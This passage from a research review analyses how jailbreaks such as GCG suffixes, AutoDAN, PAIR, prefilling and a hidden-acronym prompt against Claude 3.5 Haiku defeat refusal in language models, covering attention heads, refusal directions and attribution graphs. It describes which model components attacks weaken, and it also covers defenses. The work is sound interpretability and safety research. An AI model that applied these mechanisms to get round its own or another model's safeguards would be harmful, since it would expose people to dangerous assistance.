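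Hijacking suppression reduces everything the suffix contributes, not only its effect on the refusal signal, so it isn't a restoration test. It would also weaken a suffix that worked purely by priming. Beyond what the knockout showed, it provides evidence that the mechanism is fairly specific. If ordinary prompts depended on similarly extreme contributions to the template tokens, scaling those contributions down should have hurt performance on ordinary tasks more.

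Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, tried a more general change called attention sharpening. Dividing a head's attention scores by a temperature below 1 concentrates its attention on fewer tokens. Hu and colleagues did this within the prompt while keeping the prompt's total share of attention the same. They tested it on attack prompts, made with GCG and other methods, that had all succeeded without a defense. With sharpening, 75% still succeeded on Mistral-7B, 53% on Qwen2.5-7B, 47% on Llama-3.1-8B and 28% on Gemma2-9B. The average score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 83.2 to 80.7.

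Sharpening may return attention to the request, but Hu and colleagues point out that it could instead concentrate attention on the attack text. The model may then fail to track the user's request and not produce a relevant harmful answer. Both outcomes lower the attack's success rate, but only in the first does the model refuse because it attends to the request. Telling them apart would require counting refusals and irrelevant answers separately.

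### Attacks other than GCG

The knockout results of Ben-Tov and colleagues concern one family of attacks, GCG suffixes. These are unusual text produced by a search that uses the model's own gradients, and they sit immediately before the template tokens. Jailbreaks written in ordinary language may not work the same way.

Hu and colleagues looked for the attention shift in other attacks. For every head in every layer, they measured how much attention the request receives when the model chooses its first token, then divided the amount during an attack by the amount without one. They began with GCG suffixes of 60 tokens. In Gemma2-9B, the median ratio fell from about 0.8 at the start of the suffix search to about 0.3 at the end. Any 60 extra tokens would take some attention from the request, but the suffix stayed the same length, so its length can't explain the fall. The other three models showed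 the same pattern.

They then studied many-shot jailbreaking and AutoDAN, which evolves readable text around the request. Neither comes with a convenient series of failed versions, so the researchers made one by replacing random portions of the attack text with the letter "x". As they restored more of the original text, attacks succeeded more often and the model's attention to the request fell.

The second experiment is weaker than the one with GCG. A row of identical placeholder letters probably attracts little attention, so replacing it with any meaningful text might take attention away from the request, whether or not that text makes the model comply. Harmless text of the same length would have been a useful control. An average over all heads is also weak evidence about the particular heads that produce refusal.

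Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, examined individual attention heads and found that suppression is only partial. They tested Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B under several attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN, many-shot jailbreaking and PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt. From roughly 10,000 attack samples, they kept those where the model refused the original request but answered the attacked version, which left 378 pairs for Llama-2 and 176 for Llama-3.

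They traced the refusal direction in the middle layers back to the attention heads that contribute to it. Some heads, mostly in early layers, contributed much less under attack than on plain harmful requests, and the tokens of the attack text accounted for the drop. Other heads, in the middle layers, contributed more under attack. The refusal direction therefore stayed substantially active in the middle layers of models that were about to comply.

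This is hard to reconcile with the suffix of Arditi and colleagues, which reduced the refusal signal to about the level of harmless instructions. The two studies used different models, and Yin and colleagues pooled several kinds of attack, some of which may suppress refusal less than GCG does. They also defined one group of heads by a fall in contribution under attack and the other by a rise, so finding that some contributions fall and others rise is less informative than the results of their interventions.

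Suppressing just eight of the early heads raised compliance with normally refused requests from 0% to over 95%. An attack could therefore defeat refusal by weakening a few heads while leaving most of the signal intact. Like deleting the refusal direction, though, this experiment shows only that suppressing these heads is enough to defeat refusal, and Yin and colleagues say that real attacks may work in other ways.

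## Heads that continue text and heads that refuse

Yin and colleagues traced the refusal signal to particular attention heads. Deng and colleagues looked both for heads that support refusal and for heads that help a jailbreak succeed. They found both kinds in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and concluded that their jailbreak works through competition between the two. They have good evidence that both kinds can change the outcome, but weaker evidence for competition, because their way of sorting heads would make almost any two groups appear to compete.

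### Finding the heads

The attack is a form of prefilling. Both versions of the prompt contain a harmful request and a short agreeable opening for the answer. In the clean version, the opening comes before the marker that ends the user's turn, and the models usually refuse. In the jailbreak version, it comes after the marker and becomes the start of the model's own reply. The comparison is well designed because only the position of the opening changes.

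To find the heads behind the difference, Deng and colleagues used path patching, a form of activation patching that swaps the output of one head at a time. Let $d(P)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities on the clean prompt and another set of probabilities $P$. The score of a head is

$$\text{score} = d(P_{\text{jailbreak}}) - d(P_{\text{swapped}}),$$

where $P_{\text{jailbreak}}$ comes from the jailbreak prompt and $P_{\text{swapped}}$ from the run with the swapped head.

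If the jailbreak moves the probabilities a distance of 5 from the clean run and swapping one head reduces that to 3, the head scores 2. A high score is supposed to mean that the head carries much of the jailbreak's effect.

The paper probably describes the swap the wrong way round. In its description, the researchers put a jailbreak activation into the clean run, but a head that does nothing would then get the highest possible score, because the second term would be zero. The researchers' interpretation only makes sense if they put clean activations into the jailbreak run. The same is true of their finding that most heads scored close to zero, with the large scores in Llama-2 concentrated in layers 15–17 and 25–27.

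They then set the output of each of the ten highest-scoring heads to zero during the attack. They called a head a safety head if the attack succeeded more often without it, and a continuation head if the attack succeeded less often.

### Amplifying and deleting them

The next experiment multiplied the output of selected heads by a constant, $h' = w \cdot h$. Amplifying three safety heads in Llama-2 with $w = 5$ lowered attack success on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.4%, while amplifying three continuation heads by the same factor raised it to 64.2%. The table compares these results with deletion ($w = 0$). The third test set, MaliciousInstruct, is another public collection of harmful requests.

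| Change to three heads in Llama-2 | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 26.0% | 58.0% |
| Safety heads amplified | 4.4% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Safety heads deleted | 34.0% | 38.0% | 75.0% |
| Continuation heads amplified | 64.2% | 63.0% | 92.0% |
| Continuation heads deleted | 11.2% | 20.0% | 44.0% |
| Random heads deleted | 15.6% | 25.0% | 58.0% |

Deleting a head is more informative about the jailbreak than amplifying it, because deletion removes what the head was contributing. Multiplying its output by five shows what it could do if it were much stronger than it ever is. Deleting all three continuation heads stopped 30% of the successful attacks on AdvBench and about a quarter on the other two sets, so most of the attacks still worked without them.

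Deleting the safety heads roughly doubled attack success on AdvBench. The extra successes came from requests the model had refused despite the forced opening, so the attack hadn't suppressed the safety heads on those requests. The suppression account is about how active the heads are when the attack succeeds, which this result doesn't show.

### Recognising harm or carrying out the refusal

A safety head could help the model recognise harm or help it refuse after recognising it. To distinguish these roles, Deng and colleagues asked the models whether each request was harmful and told them to answer only yes or no. For a harmful request, the correct answer is "yes", although the model would normally decline. Amplifying a head that recognises harm should produce more correct answers, while amplifying one that pushes the model to decline should produce fewer.

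In Llama-2, 89.0% of AdvBench requests were identified as harmful normally, 51.5% with the safety heads deleted and 96.2% with the heads amplified fivefold. The share of harmless instructions flagged as harmful rose only from 0.2% to 2.0%. In Qwen2.5, deleting the safety heads left the share of AdvBench requests identified as harmful at 97.1%, but amplifying them fivefold reduced it to 44.6%. The researchers concluded that the heads mainly recognise harm in Llama-2 and mainly carry out refusal in Qwen2.5.

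The deletion result is good evidence that Qwen2.5 doesn't need these heads to recognise harm. The amplification result is less clear, because such a large change might have damaged the model's ability to answer. The test on harmless instructions can't rule this out. The model flagged none of them at any strength, but a model that had stopped saying "yes" to anything would also flag none.

If the difference is real, the same kind of attack could fit different explanations in different models. Weakening the safety heads would partly impair Llama-2's recognition of harm, but in Qwen2.5 it would leave that recognition intact and look like suppressed refusal.

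### Would any heads look like competitors?

If you delete ten components that affect an outcome, one at a time, some deletions will raise the outcome and others will lower it. Calling the two groups competitors adds little to that observation. A head that lowers attack success when deleted will usually raise it when amplified, so amplification confirms that the sorting wasn't noise but isn't an independent check.

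The name "continuation heads" is justified only if these heads help continue text in general. The researchers could have tested this by deleting the heads while the model finished a harmless sentence, or by looking for the same heads in the base model, but they report neither test. A continuation head might instead do something narrower, such as detect that a reply has already begun. It might even work by suppressing refusal, because heads in earlier layers change the input to heads in later ones. Amplifying a continuation head could therefore raise attack success by weakening a safety head in a later layer.

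Some heads that matter in a quite different jailbreak would count as continuation heads by Deng and colleagues' test, even though that attack gives the model no answer to continue, which is a reason for caution. In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) studied an attack that rewords a harmful request in the past tense. They compared requests that a model answered only in the past tense with requests that it refused in both tenses, and picked out the heads that mattered only in the first group. Deleting those heads lowered attack success in all four models they tested, for example from 42% to 29% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 38% to 34% in Gemma 2 9B. Deleting random heads lowered it by only one or two points.

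The scoring also favors heads that act early. Deng and colleagues stopped each reply after 32 tokens, roughly two dozen words, because they reasoned that a model usually refuses or continues near the start. GPT-4 then judged whether the reply gave harmful help. With this cutoff, a reply that starts to help and then backs out would count as a successful jailbreak, and one that starts with a warning and then helps would count as a failure. The experiment can find heads that determine how a reply begins, but not heads that would make a model stop halfway through.

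### Steering with both groups

Deng and colleagues turned the two groups into a defense called head competition steering. For each new token, the model runs three times: normally, with the safety heads amplified, and with the continuation heads amplified. Each run gives every possible token a score, or logit, and the method combines them as

$$z_{\text{HCS}} = z_{\text{base}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{safety}} - z_{\text{cont}}).$$

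Suppose the normal run gives a refusal word a score of 2 and a compliant word a score of 4. Amplifying the safety heads changes these scores to 3 and 3.5, while amplifying the continuation heads instead changes them to 1.5 and 4.5. If $\alpha = 2$, the refusal word scores $2 + 2(3 - 1.5) = 5$ and the compliant word scores $4 + 2(3.5 - 4.5) = 2$, so the model begins to refuse.

Running the model three times takes a lot of compute, so they also trained a copy of each model to imitate the steered one in a single run. The table shows attack success on the two test sets, then scores for general knowledge (MMLU) and instruction following (IFEval).

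| Model | Method | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | None | 26% | 58% | 47.1 | 31.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | Steering, random heads | 24% | 53% | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Steering, chosen heads | 11% | 10% | 48.1 | 29.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | Trained copy | 9% | 12% | 47.7 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 36% | 68% | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Steering, random heads | 30% | 67% | 74.0 | 65.1 |
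| Qwen2.5-7B | Steering, chosen heads | 9% | 7% | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Trained copy | 8% | 5% | 74.1 | 71.9 |

The random-head control shows that the benefit depends on which heads the method uses. It also shows that much of Qwen2.5's loss on IFEval comes from the steering method itself, since random heads produce 7.4 points of the 10.9-point drop.

The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers compared values of $\alpha$ on the same two test sets. The choice mattered a lot in Llama-2, where success on MaliciousInstruct was 28% with $\alpha = 1$ and 10% with $\alpha = 3$, the value they chose. They also don't report how often the steered models refuse harmless requests.

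The steering results add little to the amplification experiment's evidence about mechanism. The formula strengthens one group of heads and counteracts the other at the same time, so we can't tell which change made it succeed. Ordinary fine-tuning on safe replies, which uses no knowledge of the heads, reduced attack success about as much in Llama-2 (to 8% and 10%), though it reduced general ability more.

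### Seven attacks on two heads

A better test of the two accounts is to measure what a jailbreak does to each kind of head. *JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) did this for seven attacks on five Llama and Vicuna models.

They chose heads by what the heads write towards the output. For each model, they trained probes to separate harmful from safe prompts, and found the words that best matched each end of the probe's direction. In Llama-2-7B, these were "Sorry" and "Sure". The refusal score of a component $F_c$ is how much more it raises the first word than the second:

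$$rs = F_c(x)\,W_U[:, w_-] - F_c(x)\,W_U[:, w_+].$$

Here $W_U$ is the matrix that turns activations into word scores, $w_-$ is the refusal word and $w_+$ is the affirmative word. In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal on harmful prompts, and one in layer 26 contributed most to affirmation on safe prompts.

The next table shows how active these two heads were under each attack. For the refusal head, a value of 1 is its average activity on plain harmful prompts; for the affirmation head, it is the average on safe prompts. GPTFuzz evolves its prompts much as AutoDAN does, while DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon build them from rules or demonstrations.

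| Prompt (Llama-2-7B) | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |

He et al. conclude that all the attacks suppress refusal components and amplify affirmative ones, but their results are more varied. In Llama-2-7B, three attacks clearly do both, GCG and PAIR change only the affirmation head, and GPTFuzz and AutoDAN change mainly the refusal head. Across all five models, the affirmation head was more active under attack than on plain harmful requests in all 35 combinations of model and attack, though sometimes only slightly. The refusal head kept at least 95% of its usual activity in eight of them.

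Arditi and colleagues and Ball and colleagues found evidence that successful suffixes lower the refusal signal, so the GCG row shouldn't be read as showing priming alone. A single head that promotes the word "sorry" can stay active while the rest of the refusal signal falls. The measurement may also hide small changes, since several very different attacks score within 0.1% of 1, as if the scale had a ceiling.

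He and colleagues also report that the more an attack shifts the two heads, the more likely the probe is to rate the prompt as safe. The correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the model. Part of it may result from how the researchers chose the heads, because they used words supplied by the probes. Their measure of the shift also adds the rise in affirmation to the fall in refusal, like measuring only $c - r$ in the toy calculation, so we can't tell from the correlation which of the two matters.

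None of this involved intervening on the heads. The affirmation head is in the last fifth of the layers, which Arditi and colleagues left out of their search, so its activity could be a result of the model's decision to comply rather than a cause.

Under some attacks, the models refused first and then answered anyway. Token-by-token measurements of an AutoDAN example show that the refusal head was strongly active during the opening apology and then faded, after which the model began to help. The opening words didn't determine the outcome there, which is hard to explain if a reply simply continues the way it starts. With their 32-token limit, Deng and colleagues would probably have counted such a reply as a refusal.

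### How few is a few?

Several studies report that refusal depends on a small number of heads. The most striking result comes from Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat answered from 4% to 64% by disabling one head, chosen separately for each request.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, scored each head by the size of its output along the refusal direction $r$:

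$$s_h = \frac{|O_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

For each of 50 AdvBench requests, they deleted the highest-scoring heads in four Llama and Qwen models and used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies. Harmful answers became much more common as they deleted more heads. In their examples of a model switching from refusing to answering, they had deleted 20 to 50 of its 784 to 1,024 heads. Because the formula takes an absolute value, a head that pushes strongly against refusal also gets a high score, so some of the deleted heads may have been making harmful answers more likely.

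Huang and colleagues also found that jailbreak prompts lowered the combined score of the top eight heads. To spread refusal across more heads, they fine-tuned the models on refusals while randomly switching off half of the heads. Harmful answers under one AutoDAN variant fell from 71% to 0% in Llama-2 and from 100% to 21% in Qwen2. Deleting heads also did less damage after the fine-tuning. However, they did not compare these models with ones given the same fine-tuning with all heads left on, so it is unclear how much of the protection came from spreading refusal out.

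### Why deleting one head changed nothing

Kwon found the opposite in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where deleting any one of the 336 heads left the refusal rate at 100%. The deletions did change the model's next-token scores, so the software was working. Even deleting all the attention in one middle layer left the rate at 100%. Deleting the attention in the first layer ended the refusals, but only by turning the output into gibberish.

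These studies differ in the model, the prompt and the way they disabled the heads:

| Study | Model | Prompt | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Plain request | One head deleted | Refusal stays at 100% |
| Deng and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Forced opening | One safety head deleted | Attack success rises from 16.0% to 20.8% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Plain request | One head's attention flattened | Harmful answers rise from 4% to 64% |
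| Huang and colleagues | Four models, about 7B–8B | Plain request | Dozens of heads deleted | Many more harmful answers |

The difference in prompts explains much of the gap between Kwon's results and those of Deng and colleagues. Suppose that in the toy calculation the pull to refuse is 6, the pull to continue is 1, and one head supplies 1 of the 6. Deleting that head raises compliance from 0.7% to 1.8%, which a test on 100 requests could easily miss. If a forced opening raises the pull to continue to 5, deleting the same head raises compliance from 27% to 50%. Kwon tested deletions on plain requests that the model refused every time, so a head could have mattered somewhat even if deleting it didn't change any result.

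That can't explain the result of Zhou and colleagues, who also used plain requests that the model nearly always refused. Their choice of intervention probably can. They flattened the head's attention instead of deleting its output, so that at position $i$ it gave every token up to that point the same weight, $1/i$. A flattened head still writes an average of everything in the prompt to the residual stream, and later layers may treat that as a sign that nothing is wrong. If the head is deleted instead, it writes nothing, and other heads can make up for it.

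Zhou and colleagues' own comparison supports this. When they chose heads for a whole set of requests, flattening one to five of them raised the share of harmful answers by an average of 63 to 68 percentage points, depending on the test set. Scaling the heads' output to nearly zero, which is close to what Kwon did, raised it by 0 to 2 points. The two methods also identified mostly different heads. *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026) likewise found that deleting up to 20 supposed safety heads changed at most one refusal in each of three models.

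The results may also depend on the model, although nobody has run the same intervention on all of these models. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that most heads contribute little to refusal, but that refusal looked more spread out in Gemma than in the other models it tested. Size alone probably doesn't explain the differences between models. Kwon deleted the attention in one layer at a time in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-3-medium, and only the first layer made a clear difference. Deleting its attention lowered refusal from 100% to 69% but also made the text less coherent.

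Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "few" heads means and which heads they are. Fifty heads is only about 5% of a model with 1,024, but that is still enough that one head could compensate for another. Reblitz-Richardson similarly counts 67 heads for 80% of the refusal effect in OLMo-3. The methods also identify different heads. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, Zhou and colleagues' most important head is in layer 2, Huang and colleagues' most consistent ones are in layers 12 and 16, and He and colleagues' refusal head is in layer 21.

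So refusal seems to depend on a minority of heads, and usually no single one is essential. This redundancy helps when a model loses one head, but it helps less against a jailbreak, because every head that attends to the prompt can attend to the attack text. A jailbreak prompt can weaken many heads at once or, as the flattening experiment suggests, make a head pass on misleading information while it stays active.

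## A jailbreak traced step by step in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) follows one jailbreak almost word by word through a single reply from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Most of the studies of attention heads average over many prompts and concentrate on the start of the reply.

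The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of a nonsense phrase and asked the model to put the letters together and explain right away how to make one. Haiku decoded the word and began a sentence of instructions. At first it didn't represent the request as harmful, and once it did, it still finished the sentence before refusing to go on.

### How an attribution graph works

An attribution graph maps the steps that lead from a prompt to one word of the output. To build one, researchers first train a replacement for the model's MLPs. The replacement imitates the MLPs' output using features, each of which is inactive on most text and often corresponds to a concept that people can name. The replacement for Haiku has 30 million features, which the researchers label by reading passages that activate them.

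Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, define the influence of one feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ as the activation of $s$ times the weight of the connection between them:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}.$$

These influences add up, and $t$ becomes active only if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a feature for making a bomb has a threshold of 3. Features for bombs supply 2 and a feature for the word "make" supplies 2, so the bomb-making feature activates only when both are active.

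The method fixes each attention head's pattern to the one from the original run. A graph can therefore show what a head carried from one word to another, but not why the head attended to that word. Anything the replacement model fails to reproduce appears in the graph as error nodes, which have no interpretation. Researchers then prune the graph, typically to about a tenth of its nodes, which loses about 20% of the behavior it explains.

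The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku itself. Lindsey and colleagues tested their hypotheses by changing features in the original model and observing the reply. They estimate that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the published cases come from that quarter.

### The ordinary refusal

Haiku refuses when someone asks it plainly how to make a bomb. In the graph for the first word of that refusal, "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons, which combine with "make" to activate features for making a bomb. Those activate features for dangerous weapon requests. The weapon-request features, together with features for a conversation between a user and an assistant, lead to features for harmful requests in general and for refusal.

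Another example shows that recognising a danger and refusing are separate steps. The user asked for an advertisement for cleaning with two household products that give off toxic gas when mixed. Haiku wrote the advertisement when the researchers turned off the features for that particular danger. When they turned off the general harmful-request features instead, it stopped refusing but wrote something closer to a safety warning.

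The general features seem to come mostly from safety training. Replacement models trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features, while features for particular dangers also respond to ordinary text. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that safety training connects these existing danger features to a new, general representation of harmful requests. That would help explain why base models can already separate harmful from harmless instructions, even though most of OLMo-3's refusal direction appears only in the instruct model.

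### Spelling a word without representing it

The graph suggests that Haiku had not worked out what the user was asking about when it began its reply to the jailbreak with the decoded word. Separate groups of features extracted letters from the words of the nonsense phrase, and each group raised the probability of outputs with its letter in the right place. The complete word was the most likely output because it matched the most groups, but the model never combined the letters into a representation of a bomb.

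Haiku's errors fit this explanation. It almost always got the first three letters right, but got the ending wrong roughly 10% of the time. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar piecemeal process when a model completed the acronym of an invented organisation, so the process isn't specific to harmful words.

Just before the reply began, two features related to harm or refusal were only about 2% as active as they were on the plain request, and a less specific one was 30% as active. In Kwon's prefilling experiments, by contrast, the models answered requests they had clearly represented as harmful.

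The graph suggests that the refusal features had little input at this point because the model hadn't yet represented the harmful word. A researcher who measured only the refusal signal would probably find it low, as Arditi and colleagues did with their adversarial suffix, and might conclude instead that the prompt had suppressed it.

The graph can't fully rule out suppression, though, because it shows only active features and could miss something that was suppressing the harm features. Ameisen and colleagues list this as a general weakness of the method. Researchers can add an inactive feature to a graph, but they first need a reason to suspect it matters.

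### Starting the answer by copying

After writing the first word, Haiku had nothing left to decode, because every later position could attend to that word in the reply. Haiku still restated the request as the opening of a set of instructions.

Features for bombs and explosives were active at the decoded word. Lindsey and colleagues looked for features related to harmful requests or refusal and found two plausible ones, which were active at about 30% and 10% of their peak on the plain request. The next few words came mainly from instruction-giving features, copying and grammar. The graphs showed no strong path towards a refusal.

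According to the researchers, Haiku had represented both the topic and the user's request for instructions, but hadn't connected them. In the invented example above, the bomb features would contribute their 2, but the other 2 would be missing. Attention heads should have combined the topic with the request, but the graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can't show why the heads failed.

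To test the explanation, the researchers switched on a single feature for making a bomb at the decoded word. The harmful-request features became active, and the probability that Haiku's next word would be the "I" that opens a refusal rose to 85%. Features for bombs in general never raised it above 6%, whatever strength the researchers tried. To start refusing, the model therefore needed to represent making a bomb, not just bombs.

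This is good evidence that the jailbreak hadn't disabled refusal, since the model could refuse immediately given the right input. It is weaker evidence about why Haiku didn't refuse on its own, because the researchers set the feature to ten times the level it reached a few words later. One feature may need extra strength to stand in for a whole group of features, but the experiment doesn't show that a normal amount of recognition would have been enough.

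### Recognition in the middle of a sentence

After Haiku restated the request, its features representing bomb-making rose to roughly 80% of their level when the request was stated plainly. The model had identified the request from its own words, but the chance of a refusal at that point was only about 5%.

One word later, about 30% of completions still ended the sentence with something vague. After the first specific item in the list, such endings became very unlikely. Lindsey and colleagues checked the plausible alternatives at each position by hand and found that the model was very likely to keep listing items until the end of the sentence or clause. At several points in the list, the probability of continuing was above 99%.

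A modest loss of recognition can't easily account for this. In the toy calculation, cutting the pull to refuse to 80% of its normal strength, from 4 to 3.2, would raise compliance with a plain request only from about 5% to about 10%. With the pull to refuse at 3.2, the pull to continue would have to be about 6.1 for the chance of refusal to be 5%.

That calculation assumes that the push to refuse rises and falls with the features for making a bomb, which may be wrong. Those features represent the user's request, and their signal could weaken before it reaches the refusal features. But the refusal features were active. According to Lindsey and colleagues, they pushed the model toward ending the sentence so that a refusal could begin, but this failed because the sentence couldn't grammatically end there.

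*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's summary for general readers, describes this as a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms. The research paper concludes that a preference for grammatical text can suppress refusal, which is closer to the language of the suppression account. However, the evidence fits priming better than suppression as this literature usually defines them, because the features that lead to refusal were active but were outweighed by a stronger tendency to finish the sentence.

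### Why refusal came at the sentence break

After the first sentence of instructions, the most likely next word was "However", at 59%, with "I" and "But" at 12% each. In the graph, harmful-request features and features that mark the start of a new sentence together promoted "However". Some refusal features made "However" less likely because they promoted a direct refusal beginning with "I".

Haiku refused even this far into a harmful answer, so its safety training must have affected more than the opening of the reply. If its alignment were shallow, we would expect little resistance at this point.

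A sentence break might help the model refuse simply by removing the grammatical pressure to continue, or it might change what information the model uses to choose the next word. Lindsey and colleagues turned off the new-sentence features to see which parts of the computation depended on them.

When the researchers turned off the new-sentence features but kept the attention patterns frozen, "I" became the most likely next word, at 81%, and Haiku refused directly. When they let the attention patterns change, Haiku continued the instructions, with 98% of the probability on a single next word. The new-sentence features therefore seem to matter mainly because they affect where the heads attend. At a sentence break, the heads might attend more to the evidence of harm, which would strengthen refusal. They might also attend less to the unfinished instructions, which would make the model less likely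 to continue them, similar to what happened when Kwon blocked attention to forced words. The graphs can't distinguish these possibilities.

Sentence boundaries appear to affect refusals in other models too. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) studied harmful prompts that stop partway through a sentence, leaving the model to complete it. Harmful content mostly appeared before the sentence ended, and refusals mostly appeared afterwards. Refusals came later when the prompt discouraged the model from ending its sentences. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues found that the jailbreak worked somewhat better on Haiku with a version of the prompt that led it to reply without sentence breaks.

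Models may be able to learn to refuse mid-sentence. In the incomplete-prompt study, Llama-3 refused more often and sooner on one type of prompt after being trained to break off abruptly, even if that left a sentence badly formed. Its refusals barely changed on the other types.

Answer format can constrain a model in a similar way to sentence structure. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) reports that a multiple-choice format kept Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B from refusing questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, and that the format, rather than the subject, caused the effect.

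### A failed jailbreak and a mistaken refusal

A month after the original study, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a related prompt in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which the company asks readers to treat as preliminary. This prompt disguised the dangerous word less thoroughly, by putting spaces between its letters, and Haiku refused at once.

The researchers had expected this prompt to fall between the plain request and the successful jailbreak. But in its graph, features for bombs led directly to features for harmful requests, and features for making a bomb had no visible effect. If the word "make" had so little influence, Haiku should still refuse when "detect" replaced it. The researchers tested this, and Haiku refused the harmless question too.

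| What the user asked | Plain wording | Letters separated by spaces | Word hidden in initials |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to make a bomb | Refused | Refused | Began to answer, then refused |
| How to detect a bomb | Answered | Refused | Answered |

When Haiku refused the harmless question, it wrote that it doesn't give advice about creating explosives, which the user hadn't asked about. Chen and Lindsey traced the word "creating" to the concept of a bomb and to features for naming something the model would refuse to do. The first few words had already declined to give advice about something, and the model then completed the sentence with a likely topic for such a refusal rather than what the user had asked about.

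The researchers tested this by pushing the features for each source strongly in the opposite direction. Reversing the features for saying "bomb" made Haiku instead decline to help identify or detect specific individuals or groups, which it does refuse to do. Reversing the refusal features made it name bomb detection, which accurately described the request.

In the second result, the sentence remained a refusal even after the researchers had counteracted the refusal features, because Haiku had already written that it doesn't provide advice. Those features affected what the model declined to discuss, but completing the sentence grammatically was enough to keep it a refusal.

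In both the successful jailbreak and the failed one, Haiku finished a sentence it had started. In the successful one, it had started to give instructions and continued although features for a harmful request were active. In the failed one, it had started to refuse and continued although the request was harmless. Weakened refusal alone would explain only the first case. A general tendency towards consistency explains both, and it also fits the finding by Qi and colleagues that base models usually complete a refusal when given its opening words.

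The tendency towards consistency doesn't explain why Haiku began to refuse the harmless question. When Chen and Lindsey traced the harmful-request features back, they mostly reached error nodes. They speculate that words with separated letters resemble jailbreaks that the model learned to refuse during training, but they found no direct evidence.

Haiku refused the spaced-out version of the jailbreak without any visible contribution from the features that represent a request about making a bomb, so it has at least one other route to refusal. Lindsey and colleagues had suggested that Haiku answered the successful version because it hadn't represented the request that way, but this can't be the whole reason. Hiding the word in initials must have kept the other route from being triggered as well.

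### Which account fits the jailbreak

Unrecognised harm best explains how the jailbreak began. The hidden word kept the model from representing the request before it replied, and intervening on the missing feature showed that representing the request could have led to an immediate refusal. Priming better explains the middle of the reply, because by then the model had largely recognised the request but continued its sentence anyway. Restating the request both gave Haiku a sentence to finish and activated the features representing the harm.

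Haiku wrote the opening of the answer itself, whereas in prefilling the attacker supplies it. The attack had to get Haiku to start answering before the model recognised the request. After that, the attack needed no further disguise until the sentence ended.

The suppression account has the least support in this case. The refusal features were inactive at first because they lacked input, and they became active once it arrived, so the model still refused, but late. Some suppression could have occurred in the attention patterns, where the method can't detect it. The unfinished sentence might have drawn attention away from the evidence of harm, much as an adversarial suffix draws attention away from the request.

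The timing doesn't match the simple predictions of any of the three explanations. If unrecognised harm had been the only cause, the outcome would have been fixed before the reply began, but Haiku recognised the harm later and switched to refusing. The opening words didn't fix the outcome either, since Haiku could still refuse after restating the request, and usually did once the sentence ended.

Lindsey and colleagues didn't run two of the more decisive tests: blocking attention to the sentence that Haiku had begun, and repeating the experiment on its base model. The case for priming therefore rests on the features that were active while the model continued and the probabilities of its next words. Kwon's knockout gives more direct evidence that a harmful answer depends on the text before it, but it comes from much smaller models.

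### How far the case generalises

When the researchers replaced one word of the nonsense phrase with another starting with the same letter, Haiku became very likely to refuse as soon as it had restated the request, so the refusal in the prompt they traced may have come unusually late. Lindsey and colleagues expect other jailbreaks to use different mechanisms, and they present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not as evidence of how common it is.

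Claude 3.5 Haiku is also an old model, which Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists as retired since February 19, 2026. Newer models may have learned to recognise this kind of disguise or to interrupt their answers sooner.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since extended attribution graphs to show which pairs of features make an attention head attend from one word to another. It used this method to explain how Haiku answers multiple-choice questions and checks simple statements, but didn't return to the jailbreak. The method could in principle show what changes at a sentence break, and why the heads initially didn't connect the bomb with the request to make one.

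Interpreting the results would still take work. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined individual heads in the same model and found that a head's behavior on ordinary text rarely matches what one would expect from its behavior on a narrow task. One head that seemed to select answers to multiple-choice questions also picked out relevant content in many other contexts.

Heavily disguised requests are especially hard to trace with attribution graphs, because the replacement model imitates the original model poorly on unusual text. Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitalisation. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so they couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. The acronym jailbreak used ordinary words, which may be partly why it could be traced.

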